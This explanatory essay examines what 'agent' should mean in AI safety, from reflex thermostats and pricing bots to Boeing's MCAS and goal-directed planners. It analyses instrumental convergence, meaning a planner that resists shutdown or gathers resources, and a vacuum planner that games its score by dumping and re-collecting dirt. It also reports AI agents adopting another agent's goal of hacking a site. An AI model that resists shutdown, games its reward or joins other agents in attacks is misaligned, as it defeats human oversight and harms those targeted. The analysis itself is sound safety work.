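# Reflex agents, goal-directed agents, and what AI safety should mean by "agent"

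## What counts as an agent in artificial intelligence, from thermostats to planners

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent in the broad sense is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them. People, delivery robots, mail-sorting programs and thermostats all qualify. Writers on AI safety, the field concerned with how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, often use the word more narrowly to mean a system that selects actions because of the outcomes it predicts they will bring about. A chess program that searches through possible continuations before it moves is an agent in this narrow sense, but on most accounts a thermostat is not. Both senses are in current use, sometimes on the same page, so an argument about what "agents" will do can switch between them without anyone noticing.

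The broad sense of "agent" comes from textbooks. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Sensors and actuators are meant loosely, so for a piece of software, receiving keystrokes and network packets counts as perception, and writing a file counts as action. Russell and Norvig say "can be viewed as" because they intend the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. A pocket calculator, in their example, could be described as an agent that chooses to display 4 on perceiving "2 + 2 =", but the description would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. The textbook definition was not meant to be enough for regulators or people making safety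 arguments, who do need to separate the systems their claims cover from those they don't.

### The textbook types

Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function from the agent program. The agent function maps everything a system has perceived to what it does. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a revised set of slides for the book, writes it as f: P* → A, where P* is the set of all possible input histories and A is the set of actions. The agent program is the mechanism that computes this function. In principle, the program could be a table with one row for each history, but the number of rows grows too fast for this to be practical. Russell and Norvig put the table for chess at 10^150 rows or more, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. Practical programs have to be far smaller than these tables, and the textbook's agent types are different ways of achieving this.

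A simple reflex agent applies condition-action rules to its current input alone. In the textbook's running example, an automated taxi, a typical rule is to brake if the car in front is braking. The design fails when the current input leaves out something relevant. On some older cars, a single video frame does not show whether a red light is a brake light or a tail light, so a taxi with no memory driving behind one would either brake constantly or never brake.

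A model-based reflex agent adds an internal state, which is a record of the parts of the world it cannot currently observe. To update this record, it needs a model of how the world changes by itself and how the agent's own actions change it. In the brake-light example, remembering the previous frame is enough. The word "model" can mislead here, because the agent uses its model only to infer the current state of the world. It still picks its action by fixed rules, as the simpler design does, so both are reflex agents.

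A goal-based agent adds a description of desirable situations, such as being at the passenger's destination, and uses its model to choose actions that lead there. The taxi program now predicts what would happen if it turned left, turned right or went straight on, and picks the option that leads to the goal. This is planning, which means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the results of several possible ones. Russell and Norvig call it "fundamentally different" from following condition-action rules because it involves the future. Planning also makes the agent easier to redirect, since a new destination is enough to change the planning taxi's turns, whereas a reflex taxi needs new rules for every junction.

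Goals only divide outcomes into good and bad. A utility-based agent has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, so it can trade speed against safety or weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to walk to campus when the chance of rain is 0.8. They value exercise at 5 and getting wet at −10, so walking has a utility of −5 in the rain and 5 in the dry. The expected utility of walking is therefore (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, and they take the bus if its expected utility is higher than that.

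Learning agents are the last type in the book, though they hardly belong on the same list, because agents of the other four types can also learn. A learning agent keeps the part that chooses actions, which the book calls the performance element, and adds three more. A critic scores results against a fixed standard, a learning element uses those scores to adjust the performance element, and a problem generator proposes experiments. For example, after the taxi swerves across three lanes and other drivers swear at it, the learning element can add a rule against doing that again. A learning agent can therefore be a reflex agent whose rules nobody wrote by hand. Most AI systems of current interest learned their behaviour, but that alone does not show whether they plan.

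### One behaviour, two programs

The smallest example in Russell and Norvig's book is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, and it can go left, go right or suck. Its reflex program sucks if the square is dirty, goes right from A if A is clean, and goes left from B if B is clean. If it starts in A with both squares dirty, it sucks, goes right, sucks, goes left, and then keeps moving between the two clean squares forever.

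Although this behavior looks stupid, no other agent can expect to score higher under the authors' conditions. An agent earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps. Clean squares stay clean, movement carries no penalty, and the agent knows the layout but not where the dirt is. The authors call the reflex cleaner rational even though its program "has no idea what its utility function is". Rationality in this sense depends on the results an agent can expect given what it has perceived, and the designer's scoring can stay entirely outside the machine.

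A planner in the same world could calculate the points it expects over its next four actions, take the best first action, and then plan again with no memory of earlier steps. In this example, it assumes a one-in-four chance that the square it cannot see is dirty. If it is in a dirty A and sucks first, A is clean after each of the four actions and earns 4 points. B earns 4 points if it was already clean and 2 if it was dirty, because the planner needs two more actions to move there and clean it. B's expected score is therefore 3.5, for a total of 7.5. The other entries are calculated the same way, assuming the best continuation after each first action.

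| What the planner perceives | Suck first | Go Right first | Go Left first (into the wall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, dirty | **7.5** | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| In A, clean | 7.5 | **7.75** | 7.5 |

So the planner sucks when A is dirty and moves right when A is clean. By symmetry, it does the same in B, except that it moves left. The reflex program makes the same choices for all four possible inputs, so the two machines have the same agent function. Their agent programs differ, because the planner compares futures while the reflex program looks up a rule. The match depends on the planner forgetting what it has seen. If it remembered that both squares were clean, it would predict no gain from moving and could stop. *The Vacuum World*, a code notebook that accompanies the textbook, adds another program, a lookup table of ten short histories, each with the action the reflex rule would have given.

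These machines respond identically to every possible sequence of inputs, so an observer could not tell from their responses which one was planning. They behave differently once the task changes. If every move now loses a point and someone adds that penalty to the planner's scoring, then when A is clean the planner calculates an expected score of 6.75 for going right and 7 for staying put, so it stays put. The reflex cleaner keeps moving back and forth until someone rewrites its rules. But this test involves altering the planner's scoring, so the tester must already know that the scoring exists.

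It is less clear how far this worry applies to large systems. A table or a rule can imitate a planner exactly in a world of two squares, but the table for a complex and changing world would not fit in the universe. A program that does well across many new situations probably computes something about consequences, as Adlam and colleagues argue. Its behaviour is therefore some evidence about its mechanism, though it doesn't settle what the system is aiming at. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good objectives as systems grow more capable, because a system with the wrong objective may behave well when that is useful to it.

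### The thermostat

The thermostat is the most common example in these discussions. In *Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter, Wooldridge calls it overused but still includes it, on the ground that any control system can be viewed as an agent. His thermostat has two rules: if the room is too cold, turn the heating on; if the temperature is acceptable, turn it off. Turning the heating on usually warms the room, but it may not if, for example, someone has left the door open. Nothing in the thermostat represents that possibility, and its rules would keep the heating on without closing the door.

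Even a thermostat is hard to classify. Adlam and colleagues give it as the standard example of a simple reflex agent. *Intelligent Agents*, in the textbook's online problem set (AIMA Exercises), describes a thermostat that turns a furnace on at three degrees below the setting and off at three degrees above, and leaves students to decide whether it is a simple reflex agent, a model-based reflex agent or a goal-based agent. Between those two temperatures the furnace should stay as it was, on or off, so something has to store one bit of memory. If the furnace's own switch stores it, the thermostat can be a simple reflex agent, but if the thermostat stores it, the thermostat has an internal state. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook by Poole and Mackworth, puts the state in the thermostat, giving it two "belief states", off and heating. The hardware could be the same in both cases,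 and the only difference is whether the part that stores the bit is counted as part of the agent.

It is harder still to say whether the thermostat has a goal. Poole and Mackworth, in *Agents Situated in Environments*, say that it has preferences embedded in it, such as keeping the room pleasant, though it arguably does not know that they are its preferences. They call an agent purposive if it prefers some states of the world and acts to reach them, but they treat purposiveness as an assumption that the modeller makes, which suits some uses and not others. A drug-sniffing dog, for instance, is worth modelling as purposive, but for other applications a dog may be just part of the environment. This is sensible advice for an engineer, who knows what the model is for. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to argue that purposive machines are dangerous, because the danger presumably does not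 depend on the choice of model. They would need to explain when the assumption is appropriate, or identify a property of the machine to use instead.

### Earlier attempts to tighten the word

Computer scientists had this argument in the 1990s, when "agent" became a fashionable label for software. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, feared that it would turn into a "noise" term, and distinguished two uses. An agent in their weak sense is a computer system with four properties:

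- autonomy, meaning that it operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state
- social ability, meaning that it communicates with other agents or with people
- reactivity, meaning that it responds in good time to changes around it
- pro-activeness, meaning that it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

The stronger sense adds that people either think of the system or build it in terms normally kept for humans, such as belief and intention. These conditions differ because an observer can think of any program as having beliefs, in the spirit of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, while only some programs have code built around stored beliefs. Even the weak sense is more demanding than Russell and Norvig's definition. An ordinary thermostat reacts but communicates with no one, and it is hard to see what initiative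 it takes.

Wooldridge points out that even ordinary programs can be goal-directed, meaning that they act to bring about some outcome. Any ordinary computer procedure has an intended effect, which one can call its goal, and a program that runs the procedure is acting in a goal-directed way. Pro-activeness, which might seem to be the property that safety arguments need because it involves goal-directedness, can therefore be easy to achieve. He finds it difficult to build a system that pursues a goal steadily and also notices when the plan has stopped working or the goal no longer makes sense. He reserves the phrase "intelligent agent" for systems with that flexibility and counts the thermostat as an agent, but not an intelligent one.

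Franklin and Graesser (1996) argue in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that every program meets Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output. Their own definition requires an autonomous agent to be part of an environment, to sense it and act on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and to affect by its actions what it will sense later. A payroll program fails because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects errors as the user types might pass. A thermostat passes, which Franklin and Graesser accept with some embarrassment. They also concede that the class this defines is probably too large to be useful until someone adds further requirements for a particular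 purpose.

Their test separates agents from programs, but it does not sort systems by how much harm they could do. An error in a payroll program can leave thousands of people unpaid, while a thermostat can at worst make a room uncomfortable. The test identifies systems with a feedback loop, which may matter for some dangers and not for others.

### What a safety claim needs from a definition

AI safety researchers often claim that agents of a certain kind tend to do something harmful. The best-known example is instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give a capable planner the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) derives predictions about an agent's intermediate goals without specifying its final goals, by assuming that the agent is at least minimally rational about means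 and ends. That assumption limits which agents the argument covers, and it excludes thermostats.

If we drop the restriction and let K be every agent in the broad sense, the claim is false, since thermostats do not resist being switched off. Stretching H until drawing current for the heater counts as gaining resources would make the claim trivially true and useless as a warning. A definition is over-inclusive when it covers systems the concern does not fit, and under-inclusive when it misses systems the concern does fit. For safety, under-inclusion is likely to be the worse mistake, because the missed systems go unexamined. For example, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), hundreds of AI agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the company's site, which no human had given it. A definition of "agent" limited to systems that choose their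 own goals might exclude most of the attackers.

Some papers state which definition they use and why. Adlam and colleagues, who want to know whether a purely quantum system could deliberate, require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare the consequences of different actions, and reliably take the best one. They grant that other questions may call for other definitions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, counts a system as agentic if it consistently steers outcomes towards a target despite obstacles, whatever happens inside it. Other sources don't keep the definitions separate. The *Agent* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, opens with a system that maximises a utility function, then gives Russell and Norvig's definition as the more general one, and later warns that minds engaged in goal-directed behaviour are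 potentially dangerous. An editor's note from 2020 says the entry may be inconsistent with two related ones.

Four systems, all agents in the broad sense, are useful tests of any proposed definition. The simplest is the room thermostat, and anyone who proposes a definition that includes it has to explain why including it does no harm.

The next example is a game-playing policy frozen after training. A policy is a trained system's agent function, which gives the action it takes, or the probability of each action, in each situation. This policy is a neural network that played a game many times while a training procedure adjusted it towards winning. It now turns each position directly into a move, with no separate search through future positions. In Russell and Norvig's terms, it is a performance element without its critic and learning element. From the outside, it looks like a reflex agent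 that plays as if it were planning, and it is an open question whether anything inside the network amounts to looking ahead.

A chatbot that answers one message takes in text, returns text and keeps nothing afterwards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the AI systems of its day as tools of this sort, which respond to individual prompts but hold no objective from one interaction to the next. By Franklin and Graesser's test, such a chatbot would seem not to be an agent, just as the payroll program is not, even though it can discuss chemistry or write computer code and a thermostat does count as an agent.

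The last is a language-model agent with tools and a long task. The same kind of model now runs in a loop, in which it reads an instruction, issues a command or a web search, reads the result and continues, perhaps for hundreds of steps. Its later inputs depend on its earlier actions, and the record of those actions serves as memory. A user or another program gives it a goal as a sentence. It may write out a plan before it starts, but the plan alone does not show that it chooses its next command based on predicted outcomes.

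## The case for counting simple reactive systems as agents

The broad view keeps the AI textbook definition of an agent as anything that senses and acts. Its supporters argue that a system without goals can still do great damage, because the damage depends on what the system can change and how its actions combine with whatever is around it. Much of this argument comes from safety engineers, who usually say "controller" where an AI researcher would say "agent". Examples range from two bookselling programs that priced a biology text at over $23 million, which did almost no harm, to the flight software involved in two airliner crashes.

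### The $23 million book about flies

In spring 2011, Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book, for more than a million dollars each. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the sellers' pricing rules by checking the page daily. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Goucher (2011), in *Algorithmic traders gone wild*, recalculated the two ratios and found the same values, steady to about one part in a million.

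Both rules made some commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut every other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. If someone ordered the book, bordeebook would have had to buy it elsewhere, so its price had to be well above profnath's.

Against a rival whose price stayed still, either program would have changed its own price once and then left it alone. Together, they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684 in each round, a rise of about 27% a day. If bordeebook's copy starts at $100, the number of rounds n that it needs to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 is

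n = ln(236,986.56) / ln(1.268429) ≈ 12.376 / 0.23778 ≈ 52.

Each round contains two repricings, so the price of a $100 book rises to $23.7 million after about 104 repricings over seven and a half weeks. The multipliers are consistent with Eisen's figures. On the second day he watched, bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57, and applying them for eight more rounds gives a figure within $100 of the peak he recorded on April 18.

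On April 19, profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. By April 23, the price was back up to $237.19, according to *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011), so it seems that someone had corrected the price but not the rules.

Both programs were reflex agents, and neither needed to represent a high price as desirable or predict what its rival would do next. The price grew because each program reacted to the other, and as Eisen points out, this only required two factors whose product was greater than 1. Given profnath's undercut, any markup above about 0.17% would have sent the price up, though a smaller markup would have done so more slowly. Someone who tested either program alone could easily have concluded that it worked.

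Eisen mentions no sale at these prices, so the case shows a loss of control better than it shows harm. Pricing software can cost buyers money in ways that are harder to spot than the absurd prices for *Making of a Fly*. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that competing algorithms can keep ordinary prices above the competitive level without any collusion, through standard features that the largest online retailers already use. People can also pursue their own goals through simple software. In a 2016 case described by Britain's competition authority, the CMA, in *AI and collusion* (2026), two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and carried out the agreement with pricing software that only needed to follow a rule.

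### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines have larger fans than the previous model's, and the engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack. This is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aircraft, and the wings stall if it gets too large. Boeing's remedy included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that brings the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail.

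Indonesia's accident investigators describe the software in detail in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Its inputs were the angle of attack, the position of the wing flaps, the aircraft's speed and a few other readings. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, and it used only the sensor on its own side. At the time of the accidents, the rule was roughly as follows:

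1. If the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the angle of attack is above a threshold, move the stabiliser to push the nose down. The threshold and the size of the movement depend on speed.
2. When the angle of attack falls far enough, move the stabiliser back.
3. If a pilot presses the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser, stop.
4. If the angle of attack still reads high five seconds after the pilot releases the switches, go back to step 1.

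With an accurate sensor, this loop should end by itself, because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack. But if the sensor reads far too high, the reading can stay above the threshold while the nose keeps dropping. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would use the switches to bring the aircraft all the way back to neutral trim. If they brought it only part of the way, the next command started from a worse position. As the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), points out, the size of each movement did not depend on where the stabiliser already was. Repeated commands could therefore add up to more than the pilots could counter by pulling back on the control column.

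This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, gives the sequence from the flight recorder. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. Once the crew retracted the flaps after takeoff, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command, though the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

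Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. During the flight, the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5 degrees, which was 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. The NTSB later concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the left sensor's vane. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, Ethiopia's final report includes the repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS in its statement of the probable cause.

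Each time the pilots released the trim switches, the five-second count started again, so their own corrections were part of the loop. From the cockpit, this might have looked like a machine determined to dive. Their instinctive response, pulling back on the column, also helped less than on other 737s. Pulling back normally triggers a cutout that stops the stabiliser from pushing the nose down, but Boeing disabled that cutout while MCAS was active because MCAS had to push the nose down while a pilot was pulling it up.

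Boeing later fixed MCAS by changing its inputs and its rule, and did not need to identify a goal behind its behaviour to do so. According to the FAA, MCAS now uses both sensors, makes only one nose-down command for each high reading, and stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control to counter it.

### Unsafe commands without desires

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who works on system safety, turned this way of thinking into a general method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in *Engineering a Safer World*. Older methods of hazard analysis focus mainly on components that might fail. The *STPA Handbook* adds accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components, which can happen even when no component fails. The booksellers' programs fit that description exactly. MCAS fits it only in part, because a sensor did fail, though the software then did what its specification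 required.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) divides the method into four steps. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and which hazards could lead to them. They then diagram what controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Next, they ask under what conditions each controller's commands would be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause those unsafe commands.

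A controller in these diagrams can be a person or a program. It has a process model, which is its current picture of the thing it controls, and a control algorithm, which uses that picture to pick a command. Thomas (2018), in *STPA intro*, calls the contents of the process model "beliefs", but his diagram has no box for desires. The preferences in the analysis belong to the people who decided what counts as a loss.

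In the third step, which is the most relevant here, *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* breaks each unsafe command into four parts: the controller, whether it gives or withholds the command, the command itself, and the context. For example, a train operator gives the command to open the doors while the train is moving. The corresponding requirement is that the operator must not give that command in that context. The requirement is the same whether the operator is a person or a relay, and whatever causes the error.

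Thomas lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The MCAS examples below are based on the accident reports, not taken from Thomas, and three of them match changes Boeing later made.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example with MCAS | Boeing's later change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No nose-down command when the angle of attack really is high | None (MCAS was there to prevent this) |
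| Given when it causes a hazard | Nose-down command at a normal angle, after a false reading | Use both sensors |
| Too early, too late or out of order | New command five seconds after the pilots correct the last one | One command for each high reading |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Stabiliser moves further than the pilots can counter | Limit on movement |

The table is easy to fill in after two crashes. But Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, notes that accidents often occur when a controller's process model is wrong, which would have been a reason to ask early on what MCAS would do with a false reading. Boeing did consider unintended MCAS activation before the crashes. It classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and respond correctly. According to the NTSB,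 Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault behind it, so the test pilots did not face the stick shaker and the conflicting airspeed and altitude warnings that the fault triggered on the real flights. Boeing had identified the hazard but misjudged how pilots would respond to it. This supports the broad view's claim that the danger depends on a system's surroundings as well as on the system itself.

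### Whether the word "agent" should cover these cases

Defenders of the narrow view mostly write about planners, so we have to infer their answer to these cases from their general position. They could accept everything above but say it describes two ordinary engineering problems. One is specification failure, in which a rule does the wrong thing in conditions its designers did not properly consider. The other is integration failure, in which parts that work separately do not work together. They could add that engineers who find the fault can change the rule, and the system does not act to stop them.

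The flight before the Lion Air crash is good evidence for this answer. The same aircraft had the same sensor error, but a different crew used a pair of cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The captain switched the motor back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and switched it off again. The crew then trimmed the aircraft by hand and landed at their destination. MCAS had no other way of lowering the nose, and its rule did not include searching for one. A capable planner with the aim of keeping the nose down might have searched, or might have acted earlier to keep the crew away from the switches. The train-door requirement is likewise enough for a relay once engineers have built it in, but a planner with the goal of having the doors open might find a way to open them without giving the forbidden command.

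Defenders of the narrow view can also point out that much else had to go wrong. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, and *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that they concluded the crash would not have happened without factors beyond Boeing's part in it. One was a mistake in an earlier repair that left the replacement sensor miscalibrated. The investigators would have learned nothing new about these factors by calling MCAS an agent.

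Supporters of the broad view can reply, also by inference, that a system can defeat correction without working around it. The Lion Air crew corrected MCAS more than 20 times and still lost the aircraft. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. The recorder shows two short electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests that someone had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people. A definition of "agent" that excludes MCAS directs safety researchers away from software that has already killed people and towards machines that may never exist. The definition may also have legal effects, since some AI laws exclude simple rule-based software.

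This reply is convincing about harm but less convincing about the need for the word "agent". Aviation regulators had authority over MCAS without calling it an agent, and Boeing had to assess its hazards anyway. The problems were the reliance on one sensor and the assumptions about pilots, and a broader definition of "agent" would have fixed neither. Leveson's method also weakens the case for the word, because it handles thermostats, pilots and autopilots well by calling them all "controllers". The reply is stronger where software needs no regulator's approval before use, as with the booksellers' programs, because "it isn't an agent" could become a reason for nobody to examine it.

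### Verdict on the four test systems

On the broad view, all four test systems are agents. Of the four, writers in this tradition explicitly classify only the thermostat as an agent, and the other three classifications follow from the textbook definition. Including the thermostat does no harm as long as calling something an agent doesn't imply that it is dangerous. A room thermostat can do little damage because it controls only a heater, but the same two rules would need a careful hazard analysis if they controlled the cooling of a chemical plant.

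The frozen game-playing policy can't act beyond the board, however well it plays, so on the broad view there would be little to worry about until someone connected it to something else. A chatbot that answers one message can act on the world only through whoever reads the answer, so an analyst would have to include that reader in the diagram, just as Boeing should have included pilots surrounded by alarms.

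On this view, the language-model agent with tools is the most worrying of the four, because it can issue commands that change files, accounts or other machines. It is also the hardest to analyse with Leveson's method. MCAS had one command, which moved the stabiliser, so engineers could go through the conditions in which it was unsafe. A language-model agent can write almost any command, so analysts would have to group the possible commands, and the groups might leave out something important.

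## The case for limiting the concern to goal-directed planners

People who reserve the word "agent" for planners can accept that simple software kills people, as MCAS did, but their concern is that a capable system might resist correction or gather resources whatever its goal is. They argue that only a system that predicts consequences would have a reason to do this. Their case depends on the instrumental convergence argument, so it matters which of its steps require a planner.

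### The argument, premise by premise

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave one of the earliest versions of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argues that systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully, because advanced systems will have "drives" towards things like self-protection and acquiring resources. A drive, in his sense, is a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. His usual example is a chess robot. A robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so Omohundro predicts in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a powerful enough one will try to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. He predicts that it will also try to break into other machines and copy itself.

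The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the argument "instrumental convergence". In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he requires the shared intermediate aims to be useful in a wide range of situations and for a wide range of final goals, which are goals an agent pursues for their own sake. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom repeated the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

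Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, compresses the case for self-protection into a single sentence about chess and reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with it. The sentence is easy partly because it leaves several premises unstated. Here is a fuller version for shutdown, in which (R) marks each premise that requires the system to represent consequences:

1. The system has a final goal.
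2. Success depends partly on what happens later.
3. The system would do more for its goal if it kept running than if someone switched it off.
4. (R) The system's model of the world includes the system itself, the chance that someone will switch it off, and what that would do to the goal.
5. (R) The system compares its possible actions by their predicted effect on the goal and takes the best one.
6. Some action that makes a shutdown less likely would serve the goal better than any action that doesn't.

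If all six premises hold and the system's predictions are accurate, it will act to make a shutdown less likely. Replacing "kept running" with "had more money, energy or computing power" gives the argument for gathering resources. Omohundro's qualification about counteracting a drive applies to premise 6. If a chess robot's goal also included letting people switch it off, guarding the plug might no longer be its best option.

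The argument applies to a room thermostat until premise 4. We can say that the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, and that success depends on the temperature tonight as well as now. Premise 3 is true because an unplugged thermostat can't keep the room warm. Premise 4 fails because the thermostat has only a temperature reading, two rules and perhaps one stored bit, and none of these represents being unplugged. Premise 5 also fails, because the thermostat follows a rule without comparing anything.

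Even with a robot arm that could guard its plug, the thermostat would not resist being unplugged, because neither of its rules involves the arm. If an engineer added a rule to push away any hand that came near the plug, the thermostat would resist shutdown without predicting anything, but only because the engineer had programmed it to. Instrumental convergence is alarming because it predicts resistance that nobody programmed or asked for.

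Premise 4 also excludes most planners built to play games. *The AI Risk Spectrum* illustrates agency with AlphaZero, a program that searches a tree of possible moves in games such as chess or Go and picks the most promising path. Every point in the tree is a board position, so the tree cannot represent someone cutting the power. AlphaZero therefore fails premise 4, and the argument does not apply to it even though it satisfies premise 5 during a game. For the argument to apply to Omohundro's robot, the robot would need a model of itself as a machine in a room, with a plug that people can pull.

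### How general the argument is

In the summary of his paper, Omohundro says that the drives will appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", by which he seems to mean any way of building a planner. In the talk, he says it makes no difference whether the builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. But he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, and one of his main steps applies only if the system has some ability to model the future effects of its actions.

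Omohundro also expects imperfect planners to turn into better ones. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each trip costs $100, it will willingly travel from Memphis to Chicago, then to New York, then to Memphis, and end up back where it started, $300 poorer. Omohundro argues that a system able to examine and modify itself would find such inconsistencies and remove those worth the effort of fixing, and that in the limit it would behave like the rational agent of economics.

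Bostrom is more doubtful about a related flaw, beliefs that break the rules of probability. A clever bookmaker could exploit such beliefs, but an agent that doesn't expect to meet one, or that never bets, may lose little by keeping them. Either way, the process only begins once a system can predict the losses its flaws will cause, so it can't turn a thermostat into a planner, though it can improve a system that already plans.

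Bostrom describes five intermediate aims, and for each of them he gives circumstances in which an agent might do better without it.

| Intermediate aim | Why it serves most final goals | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | The agent can do more for its goal later | A copy of the agent could do the work |
| Keeping the same final goal | A later self with another goal would work for something else | Others would make better deals with an agent whose goals they trusted |
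| Better reasoning | Better decisions | Reliable advice is available, or the improvement costs too much |
| Better technology | More results from the same inputs | Obtaining it and learning to use it cost more than it brings |
| More resources | Most projects use matter, energy and time | Acquiring them is expensive, or rivals already hold them |

An agent would have to weigh costs against benefits to notice any of the exceptions in the last column, so Bostrom assumes a planner in his qualifications as well as in his thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and he thinks more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise which intermediate aims would serve them.

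A small goal may not limit what a planner does. In Bostrom's example, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips makes them, then keeps gathering resources to recheck the count. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking uses up nothing it cares about. In practice, checking nearly always uses up something, so the example is better evidence that a small goal can fail to limit an agent than that it usually will.

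### A vacuum cleaner that makes its own dirt

Russell and Norvig use the example of a vacuum cleaner to warn designers about how they score a machine. If the score is the amount of dirt collected, a rational cleaner can raise it by dumping the dirt back on the floor and collecting it again. A small version of the problem shows which kind of cleaner would discover this strategy.

Squares A and B each hold one unit of dirt. The cleaner starts in A and has eight steps. In each step it can suck up one unit, move to the other square, or dump one unit it is carrying. It scores a point for every unit it sucks up, even if it has collected that unit before.

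Under its old rule, the reflex cleaner cleans A, moves to B, cleans B, and spends the other five steps moving back and forth. Its total is 2 units. The rule doesn't include dumping, so adding that action doesn't change what the cleaner does.

The planner compares the predicted totals of different sequences of actions. Dumping earns nothing by itself, but dumping and then sucking earns a point every two steps. Let s be the number of units the planner collects and d the number of times it dumps. Then:

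- if it stays in A, s + d ≤ 8 and s ≤ d + 1, so 2s ≤ 9
- if it moves once to B, s + d ≤ 7 and s ≤ d + 2, so 2s ≤ 9 again.

Since s is a whole number, the planner can collect at most 4 units, and further moves would waste steps. Over 1,000 steps, the planner can collect 500 units, while the reflex cleaner still collects 2.

Several plans reach 4 units but leave the floor in very different states. The last column of this table uses the scoring from the earlier vacuum example, one point for each clean square after each step. Both planners collect their fourth unit on the seventh step and spend the eighth moving.

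| Behaviour over eight steps | Units collected | Points for clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex rule | 2 | 14 |
| Planner that cleans A and B, then dumps and re-collects in B | 4 | 12 |
| Planner that dumps and re-collects in A | 4 | 5 |

The planner has no reason to prefer either of the last two rows, so it may never clean B. The designers made the mistake by counting dirt collected, and the reflex cleaner works well despite it. If they had counted clean squares instead, dumping would have lost points, and the planner would have cleaned both squares and then left them alone.

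The planner also has to look two steps ahead to find the loophole. On a clean floor, every action earns 0 in the next step, so dumping would offer no advantage to a planner that looked only one step ahead. A reflex cleaner could use the same loophole and also collect 4 units if its rule were to suck when the square is dirty and dump when it is clean. However, a person or a training process would first have to find that rule, whereas the planner finds the trick while it is running.

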